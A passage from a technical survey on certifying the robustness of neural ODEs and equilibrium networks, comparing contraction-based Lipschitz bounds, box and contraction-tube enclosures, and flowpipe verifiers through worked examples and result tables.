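and the lower corner z̲ satisfies the same equation with upper and lower values exchanged. On the upper face of coordinate i, no permitted input can then produce a positive velocity in that coordinate. The lower face works the same way, so by Nagumo's theorem no trajectory leaves the box, and the resting state of every permitted input must be inside.

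Together, the box's two corners solve an equilibrium network with twice as many units. Splitting each off-diagonal weight by its sign leaves the sum of absolute values in each row unchanged, so the larger network's weight matrix has the same maximum-norm logarithmic norm as W. If μ < 1, the box exists, and finding it takes about as much computation as running a network of twice the size.

When x ranges from −1.5 to −0.5, the single unit with gain 2 is inactive throughout, so both corners of the box are 0 and the resting state doesn't move. The global gain only bounds this movement by 1. For x between 0.5 and 1.5, the box is [1, 3], which agrees with the global bound. The box always lies within the region that the maximum-norm gain allows, by the same argument that proved the gain.

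However, boxes ignore relations between units. If two units both settle at 2x and a class score is the difference between them, the score is always 0, but for x between 0.5 and 1.5 the box allows any score between −2 and 2.

The box can also give a local Lipschitz constant. For feedforward networks, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, bound each neuron's input over a region, identify the ReLUs that are always active or always inactive there, and solve a semidefinite program with the narrower range of slopes. The same idea works for an equilibrium network, where an inactive unit drops out of W. If one row of W sums to 0.9 and all the others to at most 0.5, the global gain for ‖U‖ = 1 is 10. In a region where the unit with the large row is always inactive, the gain is 2.

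Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, keep more of the relations between units. They write z = ReLU(a) for each unit as the conditions z(z − a) = 0, z ≥ a and z ≥ 0. For each rival class, they then maximise its lead over the predicted class across all permitted inputs. Products of variables make this problem hard to solve exactly, so they replace the products with entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. This gives a semidefinite program whose optimal value is an upper bound on the rival's lead. If the bound is negative for every rival, the prediction is robust.

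On MNIST, this direct method certified more inputs than the Lipschitz bound of Pabbaraju and colleagues. Tighter Lipschitz constants and ellipsoids around the possible outputs also improved on that bound, but by less. The networks were far more robust to Euclidean perturbations than to maximum-norm ones. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. An equilibrium network has only one hidden layer, which keeps the matrix smaller than for a deep network, but a colour image alone contributes thousands of rows.

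*Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models* (Müller, Staab and colleagues, 2021) presents a verifier, intended to be both precise and scalable, that runs the fixed-point solver on sets of states instead of single states. Once a step maps a set into itself for all permitted inputs, the solver can never leave that set, so the set contains every resting state. One successful check is enough, whereas the flowpipe computation in the first section has to check that a set maps into itself at every time step. On his web page for the semidefinite approach, Chen calls this verifier the state of the art.

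### Work from 2026

Recent papers on equilibrium networks concern the existence and computation of the fixed point more than robustness to altered inputs. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) analyzes the effect of storing a deployed network's weights with fewer bits. Rounding replaces W with W + E. Since this raises the logarithmic norm by at most ‖E‖, the rounded network still has a unique solution if ‖E‖ < m in the Euclidean norm. The same condition guarantees that the solver converges, both for predictions and for training gradients.

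Rounding also weakens the robustness certificate. With m = 0.5 and ‖U‖ = 1, an error of ‖E‖ = 0.05 raises the bound on the gain from 2 to 1/0.45, about 2.2. The resting state moves by at most ‖E‖·‖z‖/(m − ‖E‖), so a certificate for the original network does not automatically apply to the rounded one. The experiments tested how well the threshold predicts convergence for a single-layer network on MNIST at 3 to 32 bits. They did not test performance at a realistic scale.

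*Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) restructures larger image classifiers so that the fixed-point iterations provably converge, with speedups of up to 4.75 times on CIFAR-10. It controls the Lipschitz constant with respect to the hidden state. Keeping this constant below 1 ensures convergence, but a certified radius also requires a bound on the response to the input. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (2026) uses continuation, which follows the solution of an equation as the equation gradually changes, and gives polynomial bounds on computation.

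## Which kind of stability limits the effect of a perturbation

A certified radius depends on how much the flow map can stretch distances by time T. Designers of robust neural ODEs have relied on several kinds of stability, and not all of them limit this stretching. In *Stable Neural Flows*, Massaroli, Poli and colleagues (2020) built provably asymptotically stable models and expected them to be robust as a result. SODEF relies on the same property. Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate argued instead that asymptotic stability may be the wrong property and that a robust model needs contraction.

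### Four properties

Control theorists often state stability with a function β(r, t) that is zero at r = 0, grows with r and falls to zero as t increases. Four properties matter here:

- Global asymptotic stability of an equilibrium x*: ‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x*‖, t).
- Input-to-state stability: ‖x(t) − x*‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x*‖, t) + γ(the largest ‖u‖ up to time t).
- Incremental stability: ‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − y(0)‖, t).
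- Contraction: ‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ C·e^(−ρt)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖, with ρ > 0.

Each inequality must hold for all starting states. Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989 for equations dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is a disturbance, such as numerical error, that acts throughout the motion. In the inequality for input-to-state stability, x* is the equilibrium for u = 0, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. David Angeli developed incremental stability in a 2002 paper, along with a version for two trajectories with different inputs u and v. That version adds a term γ(the largest ‖u − v‖).

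Contraction with C = 1 gives this last version with explicit constants. Suppose the equation contracts at rate ρ for every input, and changing the input by an amount δ changes the velocity by at most L_u·δ. Then

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ e^(−ρT)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖ + (L_u/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρT))·δ.

The first term applies to models that use the image as the starting state, and the second applies to models that feed the image into the dynamics. As T grows, the second term approaches L_u/ρ, the gain of an equilibrium network.

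Input-to-state stability measures the distance to one fixed point, so it doesn't directly compare a clean input with a perturbed one. It can still certify a prediction if the measured quantity is the classification loss instead of the state. LyaNet's theorem has this form, with log 2 as the limit on the loss.

### Which property implies which

Contraction implies incremental stability, with β(r, t) = C·e^(−ρt)·r. Incremental stability implies that any equilibrium is asymptotically stable, because an equilibrium is itself a trajectory. Input-to-state stability implies asymptotic stability when u = 0. None of these implications holds in reverse, and incremental stability and input-to-state stability do not imply each other.

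Consider first a system that is asymptotically stable and input-to-state stable but not incrementally stable. Take the flow from the section on Hamiltonian networks that circles the origin at r² radians per unit of time, and add a decay term:

dx/dt = −x + ‖x‖²·Sx + u, where S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

The rotation is perpendicular to x, so it does not change the distance to the origin. That distance therefore satisfies ‖x(t)‖ ≤ e^(−t)·‖x(0)‖ + (the largest ‖u‖), which is a strong input-to-state bound. However, the distance between two trajectories can grow even with u = 0. If they start on the same ray at radii 5 and 5.01, the outer one turns faster, and at time 1 they are 0.08 apart, eight times their initial distance. If they start at radii 50 and 50.01, they are 7.9 apart at time 1. An initial distance of 0.01 can lead to an arbitrarily large distance at time 1 if the radius is large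 enough, so no function β of initial distance and time can bound the distance between trajectories for all starting states.

On a bounded region, distances between this system's trajectories do satisfy the contraction inequality. Within radius 5, ρ = 1 and C is about 25. The decay rate is the same as for the distance to the origin, but the constant is 25 times larger, and at T = 1 it affects the bound more than the rate does.

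With u = 0, the equation dx/dt = −x + xu contracts at rate 1 and is therefore incrementally stable. It is not input-to-state stable, because a constant disturbance u = 2 changes it to dx/dt = x, and every nonzero state then grows without limit. A proof of contraction for an undisturbed equation therefore does not cover perturbations that enter the dynamics.

The system dx/dt = −x³ is incrementally stable but not contracting. The distance d between two trajectories falls at a rate of at least d³/4, so d(t) ≤ d(0)/√(1 + d(0)²·t/2). This bound tends to zero, but not exponentially, and two states near 0 hardly approach each other by T = 1. The flow map's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, which is still enough for a certificate because distances do not have to shrink.

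The system dx/dt = −x + sin t contracts at rate 1 but has no equilibrium, because its velocity at any fixed state changes with time. The proof of a unique equilibrium in the section on equilibrium networks therefore requires a vector field that does not depend on time.

### A stable matrix that stretches distances

Linear systems show how much can go wrong before trajectories converge. Let dx/dt = Ax, where A has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, so every trajectory converges to the origin. The flow map is

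e^(At) = e^(−t) × the matrix with rows (1, 10t) and (0, 1).

At time 1, a perturbation of (0, 1) has become (3.68, 0.37), and the largest stretch over all directions is 3.7. Control theorists call this transient growth. The stretch peaks at t = 0.98 and falls below 1 only after t = 3.6, so T = 1, the usual horizon of a neural ODE, is almost the worst time to stop.

By comparison, the unstable equation dx/dt = 0.1x stretches distances between solutions by a factor of only 1.11 at T = 1. Asymptotic stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a small Lipschitz constant over a finite horizon.

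The Euclidean logarithmic norm of A does reflect the growth. It equals the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A, which has rows (−1, 5) and (5, −1), so it is +4. The resulting bound at T = 1 is e⁴, or about 55, which is valid but very loose.

A change of norm gives a negative value. In the weighted norm √(x₁² + w²x₂²), the logarithmic norm of A is −1 + 5/w, so the system contracts whenever w > 5. With w = 10 the rate is 0.5. But the layers around the ODE use the ordinary norm, and converting back has a cost. For any norm √(xᵀPx), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues,

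√λ_min·‖x‖ ≤ √(xᵀPx) ≤ √λ_max·‖x‖,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. Applying the right-hand inequality at time 0 and the left-hand one at time T gives

‖x(T) − y(T)‖ ≤ √(λ_max/λ_min)·e^(−ρT)·‖x(0) − y(0)‖.

The constant C is the square root of λ_max/λ_min, the condition number of P. Here P has diagonal entries 1 and w², so C = w. The table shows the effect on a classifier with a margin of 2 whose input and output layers together contribute a factor of 4.

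| Bound on the flow map at T = 1 | Factor | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stretch | 3.7 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary Euclidean logarithmic norm | 55 | 0.0065 |
| Weighted norm with w = 10, converted | 6.1 | 0.058 |
| Weighted norm with w = 5, converted | 5.0 | 0.071 |
| Weighted norm with w = 10, conversion omitted | 0.61 | 0.58 (not valid) |

Omitting the conversion gives a radius six times as large as the exact stretch allows. The best of these weights is w = 5, where the rate is zero, much as in the earlier maximum-norm example. The true stretch is 3.7, so no choice of norm can give a valid bound below that.

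A definition of contraction that allows any constant C guarantees a Lipschitz constant below 1 only when T > ln(C)/ρ. For C = 10 and ρ = 0.5, that means T > 4.6. Control theorists have a good reason to allow the constant. All norms on a finite-dimensional space agree up to a constant factor, so changing the norm or the units changes C but not ρ, and contraction becomes a property of the system itself. For a linear system with a fixed matrix, this version of contraction means only that every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is the same as asymptotic stability. In practice, the two camps differ over whether C must be bounded.

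### What the published models prove

The table compares five designs by what their designers prove about the ODE layer.

| Model | Proven property | At which states | Norm | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural flows | Isolated minima of an energy are asymptotically stable | An unspecified neighbourhood of each minimum | None | Infinite |
| TisODE | A state's distance from later points on its own trajectory is bounded | Points on one trajectory | Euclidean | From T to 2T |
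| SODEF | Some vector field meets its conditions | Features at time 0, on average | None stated | Infinite |
| Ortho-ODE | Distances grow by at most e^(LT), with L ≥ 0 | All states | Euclidean | Any T |
| Contractive Hamiltonian | The flow map's Lipschitz constant is below 1 | All states | Euclidean | Any T |

Only the last row gives a Lipschitz constant below 1. Purohit likens the Grönwall bound behind Ortho-ODE to contraction, but that bound can never show that a perturbation shrinks.

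Stable neural flows are gradient flows, dx/dt = −∇ε(x, u), where the energy ε is a smooth trained network that is bounded below, and u is the model's input. Energy falls along every trajectory, so it serves as a Lyapunov function around each isolated minimum. The energy may curve downward in places, unlike the convex energies in the section on Euclidean contraction, and in those places the flow pushes neighbouring states apart. For example, dx/dt = x − x³ is a gradient flow with two attracting equilibria, and it stretches small distances around 0 by a factor of 2.7 by T = 1.

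Massaroli and colleagues concede that the state is not guaranteed to be close to equilibrium at the end of a bounded horizon, and they add a training penalty on the final velocity to encourage it. They claim robustness to perturbed inputs, but their experiments fit the function y = −u and classify points in the plane, without measuring the effect of a perturbation.

Gradient flows have an advantage here because their Jacobian, which is minus the Hessian of the energy, is symmetric. The Jacobian's Euclidean logarithmic norm therefore equals its largest eigenvalue. Near a minimum where the Hessian's eigenvalues are all at least m > 0, the flow contracts at rate m with C = 1, so the transient growth seen with the matrix above cannot occur. A certificate would require finding a convex region where this bound on the Hessian holds and proving that the trajectories of all permitted inputs stay there.

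Because u also changes the energy, one would also need the second term of the earlier inequality, where L_u bounds how fast ∇ε changes with u. Asymptotic stability does not limit L_u, as the example dz/dt = −z + 100x showed for equilibrium networks.

Two variants of the model lose the advantage. In one, Massaroli and colleagues multiply the gradient by a matrix B whose symmetric part has only negative eigenvalues, so the energy still falls. With the energy (x₁² + 100x₂²)/2 and a matrix B with rows (−1, 0.1) and (0, −0.01), this gives the system above that stretches distances by a factor of 3.7. The other variant gives the state a position q and a momentum p, with dq/dt = p and damping on p. The rate of change of q does not depend on q, so the symmetric part of the Jacobian has zeros on its diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue therefore cannot be negative, and this variant does not contract in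 the ordinary Euclidean norm for any choice of energy.

Yan and colleagues' inequality for TisODE covers only perturbations along a state's own trajectory. The steady-state penalty does not control other perturbations, even when the equilibrium is stable. Suppose a training feature lies at the origin of the system dx/dt = Ax above. It never moves, so it adds nothing to the penalty, and nearby states eventually converge to it, but the layer still stretches perturbations 3.7-fold by T = 1. A certificate would need a bound on the logarithmic norm at all perturbed features and along their trajectories, and with that bound the proof would no longer need the penalty.

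### What SODEF's conditions could certify

Kang and colleagues justify SODEF by the behaviour of z(T) for large enough T, but don't say how large. Their argument uses the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which matches the flow near an equilibrium to a linear flow through a continuous change of coordinates. Such a change can stretch distances by any amount, so the theorem shows which states converge but doesn't bound how far apart they are at T = 5. The matrix A passes their eigenvalue test, so that test doesn't bound the distance either.

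SODEF trains for a stronger condition, strict diagonal dominance with a negative diagonal. This makes every row value J_ii + Σ_{j≠i} |J_ij| negative, and the largest of these is μ_∞(J). The matrix A fails the condition because its first row gives −1 + 10 = 9. At a state where the condition holds, small differences measured in the maximum norm start to shrink immediately, without growing first.

However, the condition holds only on average over the features z(0), so it may fail at any particular one. The condition also does not involve the states that the trajectory visits after time 0.

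Two more numbers would turn the condition into a local certificate for one image. Let −c be μ_∞(J) at the image's feature z, and let K be a Lipschitz constant for the Jacobian in the maximum norm. Within a distance r = c/(2K) of z, the logarithmic norm is at most −c/2. If the velocity at z is at most c·r/2, no trajectory can leave this neighbourhood, because the contraction towards z at the boundary offsets that velocity. Trajectories that start inside therefore approach one another at rate c/2 or faster.

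With c = 1 and K = 2, the neighbourhood has radius 0.25, the velocity at z may be up to 0.125, and by T = 5 distances have shrunk to at most 8% of their initial values. This argument requires a small velocity and a dominant negative diagonal. SODEF's three conditions are close to these requirements, but they would have to hold at the image in question and with known constants. The features do not have to be equilibria, so the argument also avoids the obstacle that Kang and colleagues found in their Lemma 3.

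The certificate would still need a maximum-norm Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, to show that perturbed images produce features inside the neighbourhood. Finding a useful constant is probably the hardest part for a deep image network. The standard estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers, and Ehrhardt and colleagues cite an argument that this estimate is too pessimistic to be useful.

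### Contraction by proof and by penalty

The contractive Hamiltonian models come closest to a certificate. Zakwan and colleagues allow a constant C in their definition of contraction, but their Theorem 2 does not need one. Its proof measures distances with P = νI, which has condition number 1, so converting to the Euclidean norm adds no constant factor, and the flow map's Lipschitz constant in that norm is at most e^(−ρT/2). A complete certificate would also need to include the input and output layers, the margin and a bound for the Euler steps, as in the section on Euclidean contraction.

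In *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization*, the same three researchers write, referring to stable neural flows, that asymptotic stability "might not be appropriate" for robustness, because trajectories that eventually converge can be arbitrarily far apart after a finite time. They cite a 2013 comparison of convergent systems and incremental stability by Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller. The rotating system above supports their argument. In this paper they define contraction with C = 1, and they note in a footnote that the usual definition allows another constant.

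One of the two gaps in their guarantee is a factor of 2 in the contraction rate. They state that the system contracts at rate ρ if and only if J + Jᵀ + ρI has only negative eigenvalues at every state, but this condition only ensures a rate of ρ/2. For example, dx/dt = −0.6x satisfies the condition with ρ = 1, since −1.2 + 1 is negative, but contracts at rate 0.6.

The other gap is that training does not guarantee the condition holds. The general penalty applies only at states that the training trajectories visit. The paper's condition on the weights covers every state, but the penalty based on it does not enforce it. Checking the trained filters against this condition would take little computation and would show whether the ODE layer provably contracts, but the paper does not report such a check. It also describes a correction to the diagonal of W that would enforce the condition by construction,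 but the experiments do not use it.

Even if the condition held, the guarantee would be weak. The experiments use T = 0.1 and ρ = 2, so with the factor of 2 corrected, distances would shrink to at most e^(−0.1), about 90% of their initial values. Yet the penalty raised average accuracy from 45% to 79% on MNIST images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2. Accuracy also barely changed as ρ varied between 0.1 and 15, although the guaranteed shrinkage ranges from 0.5% to 53%. The penalty may help mainly by preventing the large expansion that an unconstrained layer can learn, in which case the contraction rate would matter little.

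## Stability-based enclosures compared with flowpipes

A bound on how fast trajectories separate can be used to enclose the reachable states, as a flowpipe does. If the logarithmic norm is at most c, every trajectory that starts within r of the clean starting state is within e^(ct)·r of the clean trajectory at time t. One can therefore compare the two methods by the size of the final set and the computation each takes.

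### Contraction tubes

A single rate c for the whole state space is often far too pessimistic. A contraction tube uses a rate that changes along the way. One simulates the clean trajectory once and surrounds it with a ball of radius r(t). At each moment one bounds the Jacobian over the current ball, takes the largest logarithmic norm c(t) that such a Jacobian can have, and lets the radius follow

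dr/dt = c(t)·r.

The ball grows while c(t) is positive and shrinks while it is negative, so the dynamics need not be stable. The proof applies the constant-rate argument to one short interval after another. It works because a ball is convex, so the segment from the centre to any state in the ball stays inside it.

Maidens and Arcak developed this construction for control systems, and Fan and colleagues automated it by bounding the Jacobian with interval arithmetic. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, tightened the Jacobian bound by using the fact that a tube only compares perturbed trajectories with one known trajectory, whereas ordinary contraction analysis covers every pair. Their method moves from the centre to another state one coordinate at a time instead of along a straight line. While the first coordinate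 changes, the others keep the centre's values, so the first column of the Jacobian needs bounds only over the first coordinate. The second column needs bounds over the first two coordinates, and so on.

For example, take

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂,

with the clean trajectory at rest at the origin and the square from −1 to 1 around it. The first row of the Jacobian is (−1 + x₂, x₁). Over the whole square its diagonal entry can reach 0 and its other entry can reach 1, so the maximum-norm rate is 1 and the tube grows. With the coordinate-by-coordinate path, the diagonal entry only needs a bound at x₂ = 0, where it is −1. The rate is then 0, which correctly shows that no trajectory leaves the square. Harapanahalli and Coogan prove that interval bounds obtained in this way are never looser than the usual ones.

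The simulated trajectory is an approximation, so a rigorous tube must also cover the solver's error. If the velocity along the computed path differs from the neural ODE's vector field by at most e, and the flow contracts at rate ρ, the solver's error adds at most e/ρ to the tube's radius.

A sublevel set proved invariant, as in *FI-ODE*, bounds trajectories for all time without simulation, but it does not shrink as they converge.

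### Wrapping error

The shape of the enclosing set can matter more than the dynamics. Let dx/dt = Ax, where A has rows (−0.1, 1) and (−1, −0.1). The difference between two trajectories rotates at 1 radian per unit of time, and after one full turn, at time 6.28, its length is e^(−0.628), or about 0.53, times its initial length.

Suppose a tool encloses the states in an axis-aligned square. At each step it applies the exact flow and then draws a new axis-aligned square around the result. If the flow rotates the square by an angle h of up to 90 degrees, the new square must be cos h + sin h times as wide. The next step rotates this larger square, including corners that no trajectory reaches, so the excess accumulates. The table gives the width after one full turn relative to the starting width.

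| Steps per turn | Relative width after one turn |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 8.5 |
| 16 | 38 |
| Limit of very short steps | 286 |

With four steps, each quarter turn maps the square onto a smaller square with parallel sides, so the enclosure stays exact. Shorter steps make the wrapping error worse here, although they usually make a numerical method more accurate. The limit as the steps shrink is e^(0.9 × 6.28), the bound from the maximum-norm logarithmic norm of A, which is 0.9.

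Several methods avoid this. The Euclidean logarithmic norm of A is −0.1, so a disc-shaped tube shrinks to exactly 0.53 times its initial radius. If the perturbations fill a square, the disc enclosing it has an initial radius of √2 times the square's half-width and a final radius of 0.75 times that half-width. Flowpipe tools can store the set in coordinates that rotate with the flow. Zonotopes do this automatically, since applying a matrix to a zonotope gives another zonotope. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2021) avoids repeated propagation by using optimisation to expand a safe region around the trajectory, but its bounds hold only with a stated probability.

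A tube can rotate too. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, enclose the states in the set

‖α(t)·(x − z(t))‖ ≤ y(t),

where z is the simulated trajectory, y is the size of the set, and the matrix α determines its shape. Earlier methods kept the norm fixed over a stretch of the trajectory and chose it by semidefinite programming. Here α can change continuously, as long as y compensates. One option is dα/dt = −αA, where A is the Jacobian at the centre. The size y then grows at a rate of at most the largest value of

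μ(α(M − A)α⁻¹),

where M ranges over the Jacobians that can occur in the set. For a linear system M always equals A, so y stays constant and the enclosure is exact. That holds for the rotation above and also for the stable matrix that stretched distances by a factor of 3.7. For a neural ODE, the error comes only from the variation of the Jacobian across the tube.

Any other smooth choice of α also gives a valid enclosure, so Harapanahalli and Coogan can search for one that makes the final set small and stop the search at any time. The main difficulty for neural networks is dimension, because the method evaluates the logarithmic norm at every corner of the interval that contains the Jacobian, and each uncertain entry doubles the number of corners. Four uncertain entries give 16 corners. Ten coordinates with all 100 entries uncertain would give about 10³⁰, so a larger network would need a looser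 bound that does not require checking every corner.

### Local and global rates

The equation dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh x has attracting equilibria at about −1.915 and 1.915 and an unstable one at 0. Suppose a classifier uses the sign of x at time 3 and the perturbed inputs lie in [1.9, 2.1]. The slope of the vector field, −1 + 2/cosh²x, is largest at x = 0, where it is +1. A bound for all states must use this rate, which allows distances to grow by a factor of e³, about 20, by time 3. The trajectory from 2.0 is then at 1.92, and the ball around it has radius 2.01. The ball extends slightly below zero, so this bound does not certify the sign.

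The velocity is 0.012 at x = 1.9 and −0.159 at x = 2.1, so no trajectory leaves the interval between them. The velocity's slope in this interval is at most −0.83, so after 3 time units distances shrink to at most e^(−0.83 × 3), or about 0.08, of their initial values. This gives a bound of 0.017 on the final width, and the true width is 0.016.

Changing the norm would not give this equation a negative global rate, because a vector field that contracts everywhere has at most one equilibrium. A useful certificate for models with one attracting equilibrium per class, such as SODEF, therefore requires local rates.

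To use a local rate, one must first show that the trajectories stay in the region where it holds. A rough flowpipe or an invariant set is enough for this. In the example, an interval five times as wide, [1.5, 2.5], is also invariant. The slope there is at most −0.64, which still gives a factor of 0.15. One can then improve the rate by bounding the Jacobian again over the smaller tube. The method fails only if the rough enclosure extends below 0.88, where the slope becomes positive. In that case, one can split the input set and treat each part separately.

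The two approaches complement each other. The flowpipe can be coarse because it only has to locate the trajectories, while the contraction estimate tightly bounds the distances between them. In turn, the flowpipe means the contraction estimate does not need a globally stable model.

### Flowpipe tools on trained models

*TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) similarly uses CORA to compute a coarse enclosure of all states up to the horizon, and uses it to bound every entry of the Jacobian. It then tracks the lower and upper corners of a box by solving one differential equation with twice as many coordinates as the model. This equation comes from mixed monotone systems theory, which also gave the boxes for equilibrium networks.

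TNODEV first simulates sample trajectories to look for a counterexample. If the final box does not prove the property, TNODEV splits the input set in two and tries each half. A contraction certificate does not include a search for counterexamples, so a failed certificate leaves open whether the property holds.

Sayed and colleagues compared single enclosures, without splitting, on two small nonlinear neural ODEs. One has two coordinates and spiral trajectories, and the other has five coordinates and a fixed-point attractor. Width in the table is the side length of a cube with the same volume as the enclosure.

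| Tool | Spiral: width | Spiral: time | Attractor: width | Attractor: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNODEV (boxes) | 2.031 | 0.30 s | 0.030 | 0.32 s |
| NNV 2.0 (star sets) | 0.507 | 4.20 s | 0.040 | 2.16 s |
| CORA (zonotopes) | 0.467 | 24.99 s | 0.022 | 12.34 s |

On the spiral, TNODEV's box is about four times as wide as the other enclosures because of the rotation. On the attractor, it is narrower than NNV 2.0's result. This comparison slightly favours TNODEV over NNV 2.0 because Sayed and colleagues measured the box around each star set, a polytope described by linear inequalities on a set of basis vectors. For CORA, they used the zonotope's own volume.

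Splitting the starting box can recover precision, but the number of pieces depends heavily on how the tool chooses which side to split. The largest nonlinear test, with 12 coordinates, was a cart that balances a pole under the control of a small network. Starting from a box of half-width 0.0001, TNODEV needed 2,037 iterations when it always split the widest side, compared with 63 iterations and 56 seconds when it also considered the size of the Jacobian entries.

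Sayed and colleagues use the MNIST classifiers of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in which the differential equation is linear and has 676 or 1,690 coordinates. The corner equations certified no image when all pixels could change, which Sayed and colleagues attribute to wrapping error in a large, densely coupled system.

A made-up matrix of the same size shows how large the error can be. Its diagonal entries are zero and its other entries are 0.01 with random signs. With 676 coordinates, the absolute values in each row sum to 6.75, so the maximum-norm rate gives a factor of about 850 by T = 1. The Euclidean rate is about 0.37, which gives a factor of about 38 after conversion to the maximum norm. The true factor is about 8.

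For the image classifiers, Sayed and colleagues therefore replaced the corner equations with the exact flow map, a matrix exponential computed once per network. The table gives the results on 50 images with pixel changes of up to 0.5/255.

| Coordinates | Tool | Images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 s |
| 676 | TNODEV | 29 | 2.20 s |
| 1,690 | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 s |
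| 1,690 | TNODEV | 30 | 0.83 s |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, TNODEV certified one image in 50 on each of the two models, while NNV 2.0 certified 49 and 50. The tools treat the surrounding layers in nearly the same way, and the gap comes from how they handle the linear equation. NNV 2.0 propagates its star sets through the equation exactly, whereas TNODEV puts a box around the result.

Sayed and colleagues did not compute Lipschitz certificates, but their results also bear on them. They report a maximum norm of about 10.5 for the smaller model's matrix exponential and 14.1 for the larger model's. For a linear equation, this norm is the exact Lipschitz constant of the flow map. The maximum-norm ball given by this constant always contains TNODEV's box, which has a separate width for each coordinate, so with the same surrounding layers the ball could certify at most 29 and 30 images. A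 star set preserves the relations between coordinates, which a single distance discards. These models were not trained to be contractive, so the figures do not show how a contractive model would perform.

### Verifiers on networks that contract

If a model does contract, flowpipes and related methods may also benefit. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose verifiers on networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. These are feed-forward networks, not neural ODEs, but one family of convolutional networks imitates a contracting flow, with each of D blocks multiplying maximum-norm distances by at most λ < 1. If the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant L, perturbing an input by ε changes its features by at most L·λ^D·ε. Troxell and colleagues set the score of the correct class high enough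 to outweigh this change.

All five verifiers solved all 50 of these problems, with average times between 2 and 232 seconds. No verifier solved every problem in any other family of 20 or more. In one family of 14 problems, in which pairs of neurons can never both be inactive, the verifiers solved between 0 and 14 problems.

The choice of norm helps explain the success on contracting networks. In the maximum norm, the condition λ < 1 limits the sum of absolute weights into each unit. Simple interval arithmetic multiplies the width of a box by that same sum, so it shrinks the box at every block, which is enough to reproduce the hand proof. Troxell and colleagues did not build networks that contract only in the Euclidean norm, and the result would probably not carry over to them. For example, a layer that rotates two coordinates by 45 degrees and scales them by 0.9 brings all states closer together,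 but it enlarges an axis-aligned box by a factor of 1.27.

Their tests also showed that several verifiers classified provably robust networks as not robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances. A bug in one popular verifier made it classify non-robust networks as robust, and its developers have since fixed this. A certificate that multiplies a few norms is much easier to check than the run of a large program, although rounding errors can affect the certificate too.

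### What the hardness result leaves open

*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves a hardness result for neural ODEs with five coordinates that suggests why restricting the dynamics might help. The proof builds a vector field whose solver steps simulate a Turing machine. The state stores the machine's memory as digits in base 4, and the number of solver steps corresponds to computing time. Deciding whether a trajectory reaches a given region is then as hard as predicting what the machine will do.

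The result applies only to neural ODEs whose vector field changes with time, solved with steps of length 1, which need not follow the exact solution closely. Whether the exact flow is equally hard to analyse is an open question. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm also suggest that their result explains why verifiers slow down as the integration time grows, but a worst-case construction does not establish this for trained models.

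They conclude that narrower networks do not make the problem easier and that the remaining option is to restrict the dynamics or the parameters. Contraction is one such restriction. To read the next symbol, their simulation has to bring the next digit to the front, which multiplies small differences between states by 4, and a contracting model cannot do this.

Suppose instead that each step multiplies maximum-norm distances by 0.9 and that the starting states fill a cube of side 1. After 38 steps, every trajectory is within 0.01 of the trajectory from the centre. From then on, simulating that one trajectory is enough to tell whether all of them are in the region, except when it passes within 0.01 of the region's boundary. For ordinary networks of width 6 with activations such as tanh, which need not be contracting, verification remains NP-complete even when such borderline cases don't count.

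### The enclosures side by side

The table compares five ways to enclose the final states. Its dimension entries come from the tests described here and in earlier sections, so they are not absolute limits.

| Enclosure | Dimension | Horizon | Tightness | Restrictions on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowpipe with zonotopes or star sets | 1,690 coordinates if linear; few if nonlinear | One fixed T | Tight on the small tests; star sets are exact for a linear equation | The tool must be able to enclose the vector field |
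| Box flowpipe with splitting | 12 nonlinear coordinates | One fixed T | Loose if the flow rotates; splitting helps | As above |
| Contraction tube | One simulation, plus Jacobian bounds that become harder as the dimension grows | One fixed T | Exact for a linear equation if the norm follows the flow | Differentiable vector field |
| Global contraction rate | Needs only norms or eigenvalues of the weights in suitable designs | Every T | Often the loosest | A rate that holds at every state |
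| Sublevel set | 3 coordinates for the Segway, 10 class probabilities for images | All time | Does not shrink as trajectories converge | A function that decreases on the whole boundary |

Dimension is the main reason to want an alternative to general flowpipes. Zeqiri and colleagues point out that the nonlinear models in the flowpipe study by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had fewer than ten coordinates. The verifier by Zeqiri and colleagues represents the solver's possible step sequences as a graph and propagates bounds through it, rather than enclosing the exact solution. *Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, an earlier paper on the same verifier, describes this method.

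No published study appears to compute a flowpipe certificate and a contraction certificate for the same trained neural ODE. Sayed and colleagues compare flowpipe tools with each other, and the papers on contractive models compare the models' accuracy under noise or attack. Troxell and colleagues come closest by running verifiers on networks with a known contraction proof, but they count solved problems and do not compare certified radii.

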